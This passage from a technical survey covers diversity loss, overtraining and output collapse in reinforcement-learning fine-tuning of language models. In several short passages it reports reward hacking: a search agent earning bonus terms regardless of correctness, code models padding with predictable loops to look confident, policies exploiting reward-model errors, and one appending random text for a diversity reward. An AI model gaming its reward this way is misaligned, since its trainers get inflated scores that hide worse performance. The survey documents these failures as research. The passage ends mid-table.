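The flat part of the curve is not very precise. Tan and colleagues repeated each configuration three times, and scores for the 7-billion-parameter models typically varied by about 1.5 percentage points between repeats, so a loss of a point or two at a reuse factor of 25 could have gone unnoticed.

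The order of the problems also changed with the reuse factor. Each pass went from easy problems to hard ones, so in a run without reuse the hardest problems came only at the end. With 500 problems and 512 prompts per step, a whole pass would fit into a single step, and the ordering would almost disappear. This change in ordering may explain some of the difference at high reuse.

More importantly, test loss measures accuracy, not diversity. Two runs can have similar accuracy but differ in diversity. For example, Jin and colleagues' run on 616 similar problems matched full-data training on average accuracy but not on Pass@64. Tan and colleagues' result therefore shows that moderate reuse lowers accuracy only slightly, but it doesn't show how reuse affects diversity.

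### Twenty passes through the MATH training set

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 140 steps, with 1,024 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. They made eight updates from each round of sampling and used no KL penalty.

For the first five epochs, accuracy improved on both the training problems and MATH500. After that, the success rate on training problems kept rising, from 68.7% to 77.1%, while MATH500 accuracy stayed at around 72%. By then, the policy was training mostly on problems it could already solve. Over the whole run, the share of training weight on problems it solved in at least seven of eight rollouts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%.

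The later epochs lowered the policy's performance when it had many attempts at each problem. Between epochs 5 and 20, average Pass@1 on two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and Minerva, moved from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

In the paper's main results, the untrained model averages 26.5% on Pass@1 and 79.7% on Pass@256 for the same two benchmarks. If the scoring was the same, the first five epochs brought nearly all of the accuracy gain but also about half of the fall in Pass@256, so stopping at epoch 5 would have avoided only the other half.

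The algorithm may have made the later epochs worse. The final Pass@256 matches the paper's result for REINFORCE, which suggests that the run used this older policy-gradient method. REINFORCE compares each reward with a running average instead of the group's mean, so a group of eight correct rollouts still gets positive advantages. Training on mastered problems therefore keeps making the policy's most likely answers more likely. GRPO would give such a group zero advantage. But GRPO also lowered Pass@256 on MATH500 and AIME 2025, so training on fully mastered groups can't be the whole cause.

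The experiment also doesn't show that repetition caused the fall, because a policy at epoch 20 has taken four times as many steps as one at epoch 5. Separating the two effects would require a run of 140 steps on new problems. Jin and colleagues varied the number of problems and apparently kept the number of steps fixed, so their runs are a rough substitute. Pass@64 in those runs held steady up to about 40 uses of each problem and was clearly lower at about 166. If the same is true here, most of the fall between epochs 5 and 20 came from training for longer, not from seeing each problem 20 times. This reading is tentative because the two setups differ in the number of updates per round.

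### Fewer ways of being right

Pass@256 registers whether a policy can solve a problem at all, not how many ways it has of solving it. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured the number of ways directly. They built tasks with several valid solutions, such as colouring a graph, and wrote checkers that identify which solution a response contains. Their diversity score is the chance that two correct responses contain different solutions:

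$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

where $q_c$ is the share of correct responses that give solution *c*. In the noble-gas example, neon starts out twice as likely as argon, so the score is 0.44. After 2,000 steps, with argon at 0.05, it is about 0.10.

The training sets had only 384 problems, and each run went through its set eight times. For Qwen2.5-3B, the diversity score fell in 14 of 15 comparisons (three training objectives on five kinds of task, with five random seeds each). The largest drop was in a Python task, where the model solved 73 of 128 held-out problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after training with a variant of GRPO.

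Eight uses per problem is well inside the range where Tan and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy. The experiment did not include a larger training set, so it cannot show whether having only 384 problems made the narrowing worse. It does show that a policy trained on a small, lightly reused set can lose much of its variety while its accuracy holds or improves.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also found that repetition can preserve variety if the trainer repeats the right things. Their method stores one correct response for each distinct solution the policy has found and keeps training on all of them equally. Both accuracy and diversity improved at all three model sizes they tested. Ordinary training repeats the problem but reinforces only the solutions that the policy still happens to sample.

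### The overtraining argument

Chen and colleagues define overtraining relative to a chosen measure of performance. A problem is overtrained when further updates on it can no longer improve that measure but still concentrate the policy on its preferred answers. For Pass@k, this happens surprisingly early. If the policy solves a problem with probability *p*, the problem's Pass@k and its rate of improvement are

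$$\text{Pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \frac{d}{dp}\,\text{Pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

If one of eight rollouts is correct, we can estimate *p* as 1/8. Pass@256 is then about $10^{-15}$ below 1, and its derivative with respect to *p* is about $4\times10^{-13}$. By this estimate, further training on a problem with even one success in eight has almost no effect on Pass@256. Since most training problems produce at least one success, Chen and colleagues conclude that most updates in ordinary RLVR are overtraining from the first epoch.

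The weak point is the assumption that *p* is one-eighth. A problem with a true success rate of 1% produces at least one success in eight attempts about 8% of the time. For that problem, Pass@256 is about 92%, and its derivative with respect to *p* is about 20. Raising the success rate to 2% would lift Pass@256 to 99.4%, so an update on the problem could still help.

How often this matters depends on the mix of problems. If the policy solved half the problems in a training set 1% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, about 70% of the groups with exactly one success would come from the 1% problems. One-success groups would average 5 points of Pass@256 left to gain, compared with 8 points for groups with no success. Real training sets also contain problems with much lower success rates, which makes the contrast sharper. But saturation after one success is less complete than the estimate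 suggests.

Groups with no success are just as ambiguous, because eight rollouts are too few to tell which problems the model cannot solve. Chen and colleagues calculate that a problem with a 5% success rate produces no correct rollout in eight about 66% of the time, even though its Pass@256 is almost exactly 1.

The derivative explains why practising a solved problem can't raise its Pass@256, but not why Pass@256 falls on other problems, which requires the narrowing to spread to them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the damage in problems that the untrained model rarely solves. With few rollouts, the policy can commit to a wrong approach before it samples the correct one. Pass@256 can fall most on these problems, because a small drop in a 1% success rate lowers it far more than a small drop in a 50% one.

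### Whether a falling Pass@k rules out new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, drew a stronger conclusion from falling Pass@k. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RLVR-trained version at Pass@128.

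Two further observations led Yue and colleagues to argue that RLVR adds no fundamentally new reasoning ability, and only makes a model more reliable at finding good answers it could already find. On AIME 2024, the untrained model could solve nearly every problem that a trained model solved. The untrained model also gave fairly high probability to a trained model's answers to two AIME problems.

They also ran their own smaller experiment, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while Pass@256 fell steadily.

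An untrained model given hundreds of attempts might guess the right number from bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems that the models solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the untrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, which suggests that lucky guesses don't explain much of its lead there.

Lower entropy does not fully explain the gap either. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the untrained model's, its Pass@k improved slightly but remained lower than the untrained model's. Raising the temperature flattens the token probabilities, which makes the wording more varied, but it may not restore an approach that training has made very unlikely.

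Chen and colleagues reply that Pass@256 shows only the net change in solved problems. A model could learn to solve new problems and still score lower if it stopped solving a larger number of old ones. They compared the untrained model with the policy at epoch 20 on three held-out benchmarks, using 256 samples per problem. The table counts the problems that only one of the two models solved, grouped by how many of that model's samples were correct.

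| Correct samples out of 256 | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

The losses are clearly real, because chance would have put about as many problems in one column as in the other if success rates had not changed.

The gains are harder to establish. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a problem's success rate stays the same and it has five correct samples in total across both tests, all five fall in the later test about 3% of the time. Only three of several hundred hard problems showed this pattern, and luck alone would produce a few such cases, even though each looks convincing on its own.

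Gains were more common at epoch 2, when 70 of the 265 initially unsolved problems had at least one correct sample. Chen and colleagues also report that 68 problems were solved at two or more checkpoints in a row. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because a problem whose success rate stays at 0.3% throughout has a 46% chance of looking unsolved at first. It would then have about a 73% chance of being solved twice in a row over the six later checkpoints.

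Answer format may account for some of the rest. The counts in this analysis imply that the untrained model solved 711 of 976 problems. The paper's main results imply about 765, under scoring that accepts any correct boxed expression in a response. If scoring explains the difference, the untrained model had found the answer to around 50 of the 265 "unsolved" problems but had not presented it in the required form. Learning to do so would then count as a new ability in this analysis.

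In their other test, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with a particular number of successes in eight rollouts. Training on problems with no successes raised Pass@256 above the untrained model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with one, four or eight successes tended to lower it, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

This result fits the overtraining argument, but the runs also differ in the direction of their updates. Every update lowers the probability of a sampled answer when all eight rollouts are wrong and raises it when all eight are right. Jin and colleagues found that updates from negative advantages keep entropy high whichever problems they come from. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training only on rollouts with negative advantages, without restricting the problems, improved accuracy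 and largely preserved the untrained model's diversity. The benefit of training on unsolved problems may therefore come partly from the absence of positive reinforcement.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. A policy that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes the solution about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 35% of the time, although each step was already within its ability. Yue and colleagues would call this more efficient sampling, but it raises a user's chance of getting at least one correct solution in eight independent attempts from under 1% to about 97%.

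A theorem in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) suggests that Yue and colleagues' results are compatible with studies of prolonged training in which the trained model stayed ahead. Roughly, if training lowers success on a range of very hard problems that the untrained model occasionally solved, the untrained model must overtake the trained one at large *k*. If training doesn't lower success on those problems, the untrained model doesn't overtake it. A falling Pass@k is therefore good evidence that a run has lost some ability, but it doesn't reliably show whether the run has also gained any.

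### Bayesian Boundary Gating

Chen and colleagues turned the overtraining argument into a training method called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which gives most of the training weight to problems the policy rarely solves. It also corrects the main flaw in the one-in-eight estimate. Instead of taking *p* to be the observed success rate, BBG starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It then uses the *m* successes in *n* rollouts to update those odds, and averages the derivative over them:

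$$u(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\big|\,m \text{ successes in } n\big]$$

With no successes, this simplifies to $k(n+1)/(n+k)$. Chen and colleagues set *k* to 16, so with eight rollouts an unsolved problem gets a weight of 16 × 9/24, or 6. One success gives a weight of 2.09, two give 0.66 and three give 0.19. Problems with four or more successes get no weight.

If *k* were 256, unsolved problems would get 8.73 and problems with one success would get 0.27. Although 0.27 is small, it is hundreds of billions of times larger than the $4\times10^{-13}$ estimated by setting *p* to one-eighth.

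Chen and colleagues combined BBG with W-RF, an existing method that cuts the weight of correct rollouts to 0.3. They also tested two simpler changes to W-RF, stopping early and skipping problems with six or more successes. The table gives Pass@1 and then Pass@256, in per cent.

| Method | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
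| W-RF, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, stopped at 10 | 75.6 / 96.0 | 37.3 / 74.9 | 37.6 / 78.3 | 10.2 / 56.7 |
| W-RF, stopped at 5 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, skipping six or more successes | 73.6 / 96.0 | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG keeps the untrained model's Pass@256 on the first three benchmarks and achieves most of the usual gain in accuracy. The ten-point improvement on AIME 2025 is only three problems out of 30. Each method had one training run, and the paper's two sets of W-RF scores differ by up to about a point, so the small leads over the untrained model are weak evidence of improvement. The results better support the claim that training can preserve coverage than the claim that training can extend it.

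Skipping problems with six or more successes recovers most of the Pass@256 achieved with the Bayesian weights on OlympiadBench and Minerva. The exact weights therefore seem to matter less than skipping problems the model has nearly mastered.

BBG had lower single-attempt accuracy than GRPO, which scored 77.5% on MATH500 and 39.6% on OlympiadBench, about two points higher on each. BBG also has to generate rollouts for a problem before skipping it.

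BBG could run into other difficulties on a much smaller prompt set. As the policy masters most of the set, the few remaining problems would fill every batch and be reused much more often. A problem with a wrong answer key would always look unsolved and receive the highest weight. Chen and colleagues tested BBG only on the full MATH training set, so these risks remain untested.

### When to stop

When to stop training depends on how people will use the model. If it will answer each question once, Tan and colleagues' results suggest that using each problem up to about 25 times is fairly safe and that 100 times is too many. If it will make many attempts at each question, or if variety matters for its own sake, it makes sense to stop when accuracy on held-out problems levels off. After that point in Chen and colleagues' main run, Pass@1 rose by less than half a point, while Pass@256 fell by almost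 five points.

Training accuracy is a poor signal for when to stop training, since it kept climbing for 15 epochs after held-out accuracy had levelled off. A fixed number of epochs is not much better. Five passes through 7,500 problems took 35 steps, but five passes through 500 problems at the same batch size would take only two or three, far too few to learn much. It makes more sense to test the policy on held-out problems every few steps, measuring both accuracy and Pass@k at a large *k*.

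Stopping early involves a trade-off even when it works. At epoch 5, W-RF had about four-fifths of its epoch-20 accuracy gain on OlympiadBench and Minerva, with only a third of the loss in Pass@256. The learning rate in that run was scheduled to fall over 20 epochs and was still high at epoch 5, so a run planned to last five epochs might give different results.

Yao and colleagues describe two stages of training, which suggest a reason to train longer. At first, the policy reinforces good tokens that it already samples often, while better but rarer tokens gain little probability. Once the common tokens are close to their maximum probability, they gain more slowly. An occasional sample of a better token can then receive a positive advantage and shift probability away from the common ones. If this account is right, stopping after the first stage ends training just before the policy begins to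 explore.

The second stage requires a rarer token that earns more reward than the common one. Once the policy has mastered a small prompt set, no such token exists, because the common answer already earns the maximum reward. Long training could still help while some problems remain unsolved. The late gains in Wang and colleagues' single-problem run seem to have depended on the entropy bonus, so they are not a clear counterexample.

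A KL penalty does not remove the need to stop training. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, Pass@1 stayed about the same, but Pass@128 was much lower than without it. Changing the weight of correct rollouts looks more promising. W-RF, which does this, averaged 38.7% on Pass@1 and 75.8% on Pass@256 across OlympiadBench and Minerva after 20 epochs. Both were slightly higher than in Chen and colleagues' main run at epoch 5.

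## Repetition, empty answers and runaway length in small runs

Most of the narrowed policies described so far still gave readable answers. In some small runs, however, the model repeated a stock phrase, wrote almost nothing, or kept writing until it reached the length limit. Entropy fell in several of these failures but rose or stayed high in others. Few of the experiments tested whether the number or variety of prompts contributed.

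### The echo trap

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on three simple games. In Bandit, the model chooses between two slot-machine arms with names such as Phoenix and Dragon. Phoenix always pays 0.15. Dragon pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so it is better on average. In Sokoban, the model pushes a box onto a target, and in Frozen Lake it crosses slippery ice. These two games take several turns, so one rollout is a whole game. Each training step used eight starting states as prompts, with 16 rollouts from each.

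Before training, the model gave varied reasons for its choices in Bandit. In one answer it associated Dragon with patience and strength, and in another it argued that Phoenix would probably give a higher reward. At step 150, its answers were nearly identical statements such as "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon", with no reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this failure the "echo trap".

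Dragon is the right choice, so the narrowing happened under a correct reward. Apart from a small penalty for bad formatting, the reward depends only on the choice, so a policy that always picks Dragon loses no reward if it stops giving reasons. The average reasoning length fell from 66 tokens to 18 over 200 steps in Bandit, and from 307 to 90 in Sokoban. In one Sokoban game, the model pushed the box onto the target even though its written plans misdescribed the position.

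Repetition was not the end of the decline, because average reward later fell too. With PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards, the spread of rewards within groups gave some warning:

- On Frozen Lake, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, and average reward collapsed at step 90.
- On Bandit, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, and average reward peaked at step 120.
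- On Sokoban, the spread and the average fell together near step 10, so there was no warning.

Sudden jumps in gradient size, which are a sign that a collapse is under way, came later, at step 90 on Frozen Lake and step 170 on Bandit. A small spread of rewards is harder to interpret, because it also appears when a policy has mastered its prompts and every rollout succeeds. On Frozen Lake, performance was close to its best when the spread fell.

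Entropy was less consistent. Wang, Wang and colleagues list falling entropy as part of the echo trap, but in their GRPO runs on Bandit and Sokoban, entropy rose rapidly or erratically during the collapse.

### Starting states and rollouts per state

Wang, Wang and colleagues also varied the number of distinct starting states in each step, with the total number of rollouts fixed. They trained the policy on Sokoban, then tested it on Sokoban, on a version with different grid symbols, and on Frozen Lake. The second column assumes their usual total of 128 rollouts. The results are success rates in per cent.

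| Rollouts per state | States per step | Sokoban | New symbols | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 21.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| 16 | 8 | 20.3 | 21.5 | 19.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 20.3 | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| 4 | 32 | 20.7 | 25.4 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 64 | 19.9 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 128 | 19.5 | 22.3 | 12.5 |

The number of states and rollouts per state made almost no difference on Sokoban itself, where the best and worst settings were four games apart out of 256. The policy did best on both unfamiliar games with four rollouts from each of 32 states. With two rollouts per state, it won 23 fewer games on Frozen Lake than with four. A greater variety of states seems to help the policy generalise, provided each state has enough rollouts to compare.

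This result is weak evidence about the effect of small prompt sets, because the experiment varied the number of states per step, not the number in the whole run. A trainer that draws four new puzzles at every step still covers hundreds of puzzles over the run. The experiment also measured success, not entropy or repetition.

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, repeated the comparison on Sokoban with a 3-billion-parameter model. The success rate was 15.6% with eight states per step, 24.2% with 32, 18.8% with 64 and 23.6% with 128. It was lowest with eight states, the default in both papers, but did not rise steadily with the number of states.

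Another result suggests that differences in reward matter more than the number of states. Wang, Wang and colleagues discarded the starting states whose rollouts earned the most similar rewards. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping three-quarters of the states delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half, or four of the eight in each update, prevented it.

### Varied answers that ignore the prompt

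Wang, Gui and colleagues describe a failure that entropy cannot detect. In "template collapse", a model's reasoning varies from one attempt to the next but no longer depends on the prompt. They start from a standard identity:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Here *X* is the prompt and *Z* is the reasoning. The last term is the variety among answers to the same prompt, which logged entropy reflects. The mutual information *I(X;Z)* measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt, and it can fall to zero while the last term stays high.

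To estimate it, the trainer computes the probability of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch, then checks whether the prompt that produced it gives the highest probability. "The box is two squares left of the target" fits only some Sokoban puzzles, while "I should push the box towards the target" fits them all. With 64 prompts, random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time.

In training without filtering, this matching accuracy fell before the success rate did, while entropy rose. Across runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and amounts of filtering, the best version of the measure had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, while entropy's was between −0.11 and −0.14. The measure's correlation is modest, so it is useful as a warning but doesn't reliably predict success.

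The proposed cause is a loss of learning signal, in which the reward gradient shrinks while the KL penalty and entropy bonus keep changing the policy. Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and found that the reward gradient grew with variance, while the gradient from the other two terms stayed the same size. On low-variance prompts, the policy is therefore mostly learning to stay varied and close to the reference model, and it can do both without using the prompt. The gibberish in the single-problem mathematics run probably had a similar cause.

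Training on a small prompt set could reach this stage sooner because the policy masters the prompts sooner, but this remains a conjecture. The matching test cannot detect the problem when training uses only one prompt, since there is no other prompt to confuse it with. The test would then need prompts from outside the training set.

### Verma's search agent

Verma trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. In the first version, which had no entropy control, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Learning stalled as the rollouts became alike. The run didn't crash, and its reward curve could still look healthy. Verma's entropy curve interpolates between a few logged values, so we can't tell from it whether the fall was gradual or sudden.

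Verma then tried an entropy bonus at two strengths. The larger one drove entropy up until the output was incoherent. Verma's accounts of the smaller one conflict. In one, the pressure towards collapse returned, and in the other, entropy still exploded, but more slowly and after a temporary peak in performance.

Verma concludes that a fixed bonus has no stable setting. The pressure towards narrowing changes during training, so a bonus that balances it at step 50 may be too weak or too strong by step 400. This is a reasonable explanation of the two failures, but two settings are too few to show that no setting works. In the single-problem mathematics run, training with a small bonus stayed stable for more than a thousand steps.

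Two later versions changed the clipping instead. Clip-Higher only delayed the collapse, but Clip-Cov, which limits updates from the few tokens that lower entropy most, kept entropy between about 0.73 and 0.64, more than three times the first version's starting value.

The search agent also failed because it could game its reward. In an earlier set of runs, Verma rewarded correct answers, added points when the retrieved text supported the answer, and subtracted points for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy on held-out questions had dropped from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The agent was making about one search per question, and its answers looked well supported.

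Around step 1,302, its responses grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the collapse returned at step 1,416, so a tight limit was not the root cause. The extra terms paid out whether or not the answer was correct. Verma's solution was to multiply them by

$$g = F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$$

where $F_1$ measures word overlap with the correct answer and σ is the logistic function. Suppose the extra terms add up to 0.3. Under the original reward, a completely wrong answer earns 0.3 and a perfect one earns 1.3. With the multiplier, the wrong answer earns nothing and the perfect one earns 1.22.

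### Four-token answers from a coding agent

The clearest case of nearly empty output comes from another of Verma's projects, in which Qwen3-14B was trained to fix bugs in software repositories. The reward was 1 if the repaired code passed its tests and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. In about 30 steps, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and responses shrank to about four tokens.

A four-token response cannot repair a repository, so the test reward does not obviously favor one. Verma blames the combination of rare successes and updates to all the model's parameters. Rarity alone does not fully explain the result, because if every attempt had failed, plain GRPO would have had almost no signal for changing the policy. A few lucky successes may have driven large updates, but the record does not establish this.

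A later run used more tasks, about 280 to 300, and still collapsed between steps 18 and 22. Verma attributes this to a constant learning rate. The next run was stable for 146 steps, though the model learned little. Its learning-rate schedule, KL penalty, clipping and maximum number of turns were all different, so the effect of each change is unknown.

### A 7B model that stopped finishing its answers

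Clip-Cov stabilised Verma's search agent, but in a run by Yu and colleagues that used the same method, responses hit the length limit and MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. This happened late in a single pass through 8,000 problems, and accuracy stayed near zero for the rest of the run.

Reusing prompts can't be the cause, because the trainer used each problem only once. Five other objectives trained the same model on the same problems without failing. On the 3-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy of the six objectives. Because each run used only one random seed, we can't tell whether the larger model was prone to this failure or whether it happened by chance.

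It is easier to explain why the run never recovered. Responses that reach the length limit before giving an answer earn no reward, so a group made up entirely of them gives no reward gradient. Clip-Cov selects tokens using their advantages, which are all zero in such a group, so it selects none. Yu and colleagues found that most updates around the failure had no reward differences and that Clip-Cov selected no tokens in them.

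This loss of signal explains why the failure lasted, but not why the responses started to grow. Small batches may have made the run more fragile. The run took more than 4,000 steps on 8,000 problems, which is fewer than two new problems per step on average, so many steps would have had no mixed results even before the failure.

### Code models rewarded for confidence

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems, rewarding it for confidence in its output regardless of whether the output was correct. They tested four measures of confidence, including low token entropy and a high average probability for the tokens the model chose.

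These rewards helped briefly, but then the models deteriorated. The token-entropy reward raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench to 16.6% at step 30, compared with 15.4% for ordinary GRPO at step 100. The table compares the start of training with step 100.

| Measure | Near the start | Confidence rewards | GRPO with real tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
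| Entropy of responses | 1.05 | 0.10 to 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Reasoning-related tokens | 12.5 | 4.2 to 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

The count of reasoning tokens, which fell to about four, includes only words associated with reasoning. The full responses were still hundreds of tokens long.

In other results, the same rewards also produced runaway length. With 16 rollouts per problem, training with three of the four rewards ended with responses of about 8,000 tokens, close to the limit, and almost no entropy. With 8 or 12 rollouts, responses shrank to 950–1,400 tokens.

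Averaging confidence over tokens makes both outcomes possible. Suppose a solution has 500 tokens, of which 50 have an entropy of 1 nat and the rest have almost none, so the average is 0.1 nats. The model can lower this average by leaving out the uncertain steps, which shortens the response. It can also add 7,500 tokens of a predictable loop, which lowers the average to 0.006 nats. Both changes raise the reward without improving the program.

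Jin, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether real rewards could repair the damage. They trained the models from steps 50 and 105 with GRPO for another 40 steps each. The table shows the accuracy each reached on LiveCodeBench, in per cent.

| Earlier reward | From step 50 | From step 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a uniform distribution | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| Gap between the top two tokens | 14.6 | 14.2 |
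| Low token entropy | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| High probability of chosen tokens | 14.3 | 13.9, then 12.9 |

The results are more mixed than the paper's main-text conclusion that GRPO cannot repair late checkpoints. Two of the four late models came within half a percentage point of their early counterparts' accuracy, a difference of about one problem out of 279. Low entropy alone doesn't determine whether a model can recover, since the first three late models all started with an entropy of about 0.13 or 0.14 but reached accuracies from 12.0% to 14.8%.

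### Causes and the role of prompts

The table sorts the failures by their most likely cause.

| Failure | Likely cause | Evidence about prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Echo trap | Narrowing under a correct reward, then loss of signal | More states per step sometimes improved generalisation |
| Template collapse | Loss of signal while other terms keep pushing | Success changed unevenly with states per step |
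| Search agent, no entropy control | Narrowing under a correct reward | None |
| Search agent, entropy bonus | Instability from the remedy | None |
| Search agent, several reward terms | A reward the agent could game | None |
| Coding agent | Unclear, possibly too few successes | Still collapsed with 280 to 300 tasks |
| 7B mathematics model | Loss of signal, with an unknown trigger | Failed without reusing any problem |
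| Confidence rewards | A reward the model could game | Slower collapse with fewer problems |

None of these experiments shows that having few or similar prompts caused the output to break down. In the only direct comparison of prompt sets, Jin, Zhao and colleagues found that response length collapsed later when they trained on only the 279 LiveCodeBench problems (around step 70) than when they trained on 6,753 problems.

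That comparison is confounded because the two sets also differ in source and perhaps in difficulty. The amount of reuse is also uncertain. The paper describes three passes through 279 problems, which would take about 13 steps at its default batch size, but its results extend to step 136.

*RAGEN*'s results on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, hint that varied prompts may help prevent collapse. The shopping requests differ more from one another than the Bandit prompts do, rewards within groups stayed varied, and training did not collapse in 100 steps. But the WebShop agent had 3 billion parameters instead of half a billion and started with a higher reward, so prompt variety may not be the reason training didn't collapse.

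### Warning signs

Entropy, reward variance within groups, response length and repeated phrases are more informative together than separately. If entropy and reward variance both fall while average reward is high, the policy may have learned to solve its training prompts or entered an echo trap, and it must be tested on held-out prompts to tell which. If reward variance falls while average reward is near zero and responses approach the length limit, the policy is probably losing its learning signal, as in the 7B run. Rising entropy with little reward variance suggests that the entropy bonus is outweighing the reward in the policy's updates.

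A change in response length is hard to interpret on its own. Length fell in all eight training runs that Wang, Gui and colleagues plotted, including a Sokoban run that used the filtering that improved success. A fall is more worrying when repetition rises and held-out accuracy drops, as happened with the confidence rewards, while a rise is more worrying when fewer responses contain a final answer.

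Counting repeated n-grams within each response can reveal loops, which Verma lists as a sign that a policy has found a reward it can earn through repetition. That count would miss most of the echo trap, because a sentence about choosing Dragon contains little repetition. A separate count across responses to the same prompt would reveal the echo trap, and one across responses to different prompts could reveal a shared template.

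For agents that act over several turns, the number of turns may give an earlier warning. In another group of search-agent runs, Verma saw the number of turns rise sharply about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests saving the model and intervening when the number of turns exceeds 1.5 times its usual level. That threshold is based on a few failed runs, so it is unclear how often it would raise false alarms in healthy ones.

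## Preference-based training on conversational and writing prompts

A request for a short story or for advice has many good answers, and no program can check them against an answer key. Trainers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which scores responses with a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. RLHF also narrows a policy's answers, sometimes to a single theme for nearly every prompt. Experiments that vary the prompts rarely measure diversity, so it is less clear than in mathematics whether a small prompt set makes this narrowing worse.

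### How a reward model differs from a correctness check

Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If two answers to a prompt score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where σ is the logistic function. If the first answer scores one point higher, for example, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is about 73%.

Preference-based scores almost never tie. Once the policy has mastered a mathematics problem, every rollout earns the same reward and training on that problem stops narrowing the policy, but eight equally good letters of condolence would still get slightly different scores. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so differences of 0.01 produce advantages as large as differences of 1 would. The policy therefore keeps moving towards whichever style scores slightly higher.

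A reward model also scores each answer in isolation. If opening with "Okay" raises the score slightly, it does so on every prompt, even when all the other replies open the same way.

The policy can also exploit the reward model's errors. In *RLAR* (2026), three policies, each trained with a different reward model, used the same answer format for two sets of math problems, although the instructions asked for a different format for each set. All three policies scored zero on GSM8K, the set whose format they ignored. Training with GPT-5 as the judge made answers 30% longer than training that relied partly on fixed rules.

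Scoring the whole response prevents some ways of gaming the reward. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a policy that earned one reward for correct answers and another for diversity. It learned to answer correctly and then add random text. This did not happen with a reward model, which scored the added text too.

### Diversity within and across prompts

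The standard reference on diversity loss in RLHF is a study by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning on example summaries and then by RLHF with PPO. For each model, they sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured diversity in two ways:

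- Per-prompt diversity compares the 16 summaries of one post, then averages over posts.
- Across-prompt diversity takes one summary of each post and compares those 500 with one another.

A policy that memorised one good summary for each post would have no per-prompt diversity but could have high across-prompt diversity. A policy that gave every post the same summary would have neither kind of diversity.

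The table shows the average distance in meaning between summaries for OPT models of five sizes. The distance is calculated using a network that turns text into vectors, and is zero for identical texts.

| Parameters | Per prompt, supervised | Per prompt, RLHF | Across prompts, supervised | Across prompts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 350 million | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
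| 1.3 billion | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
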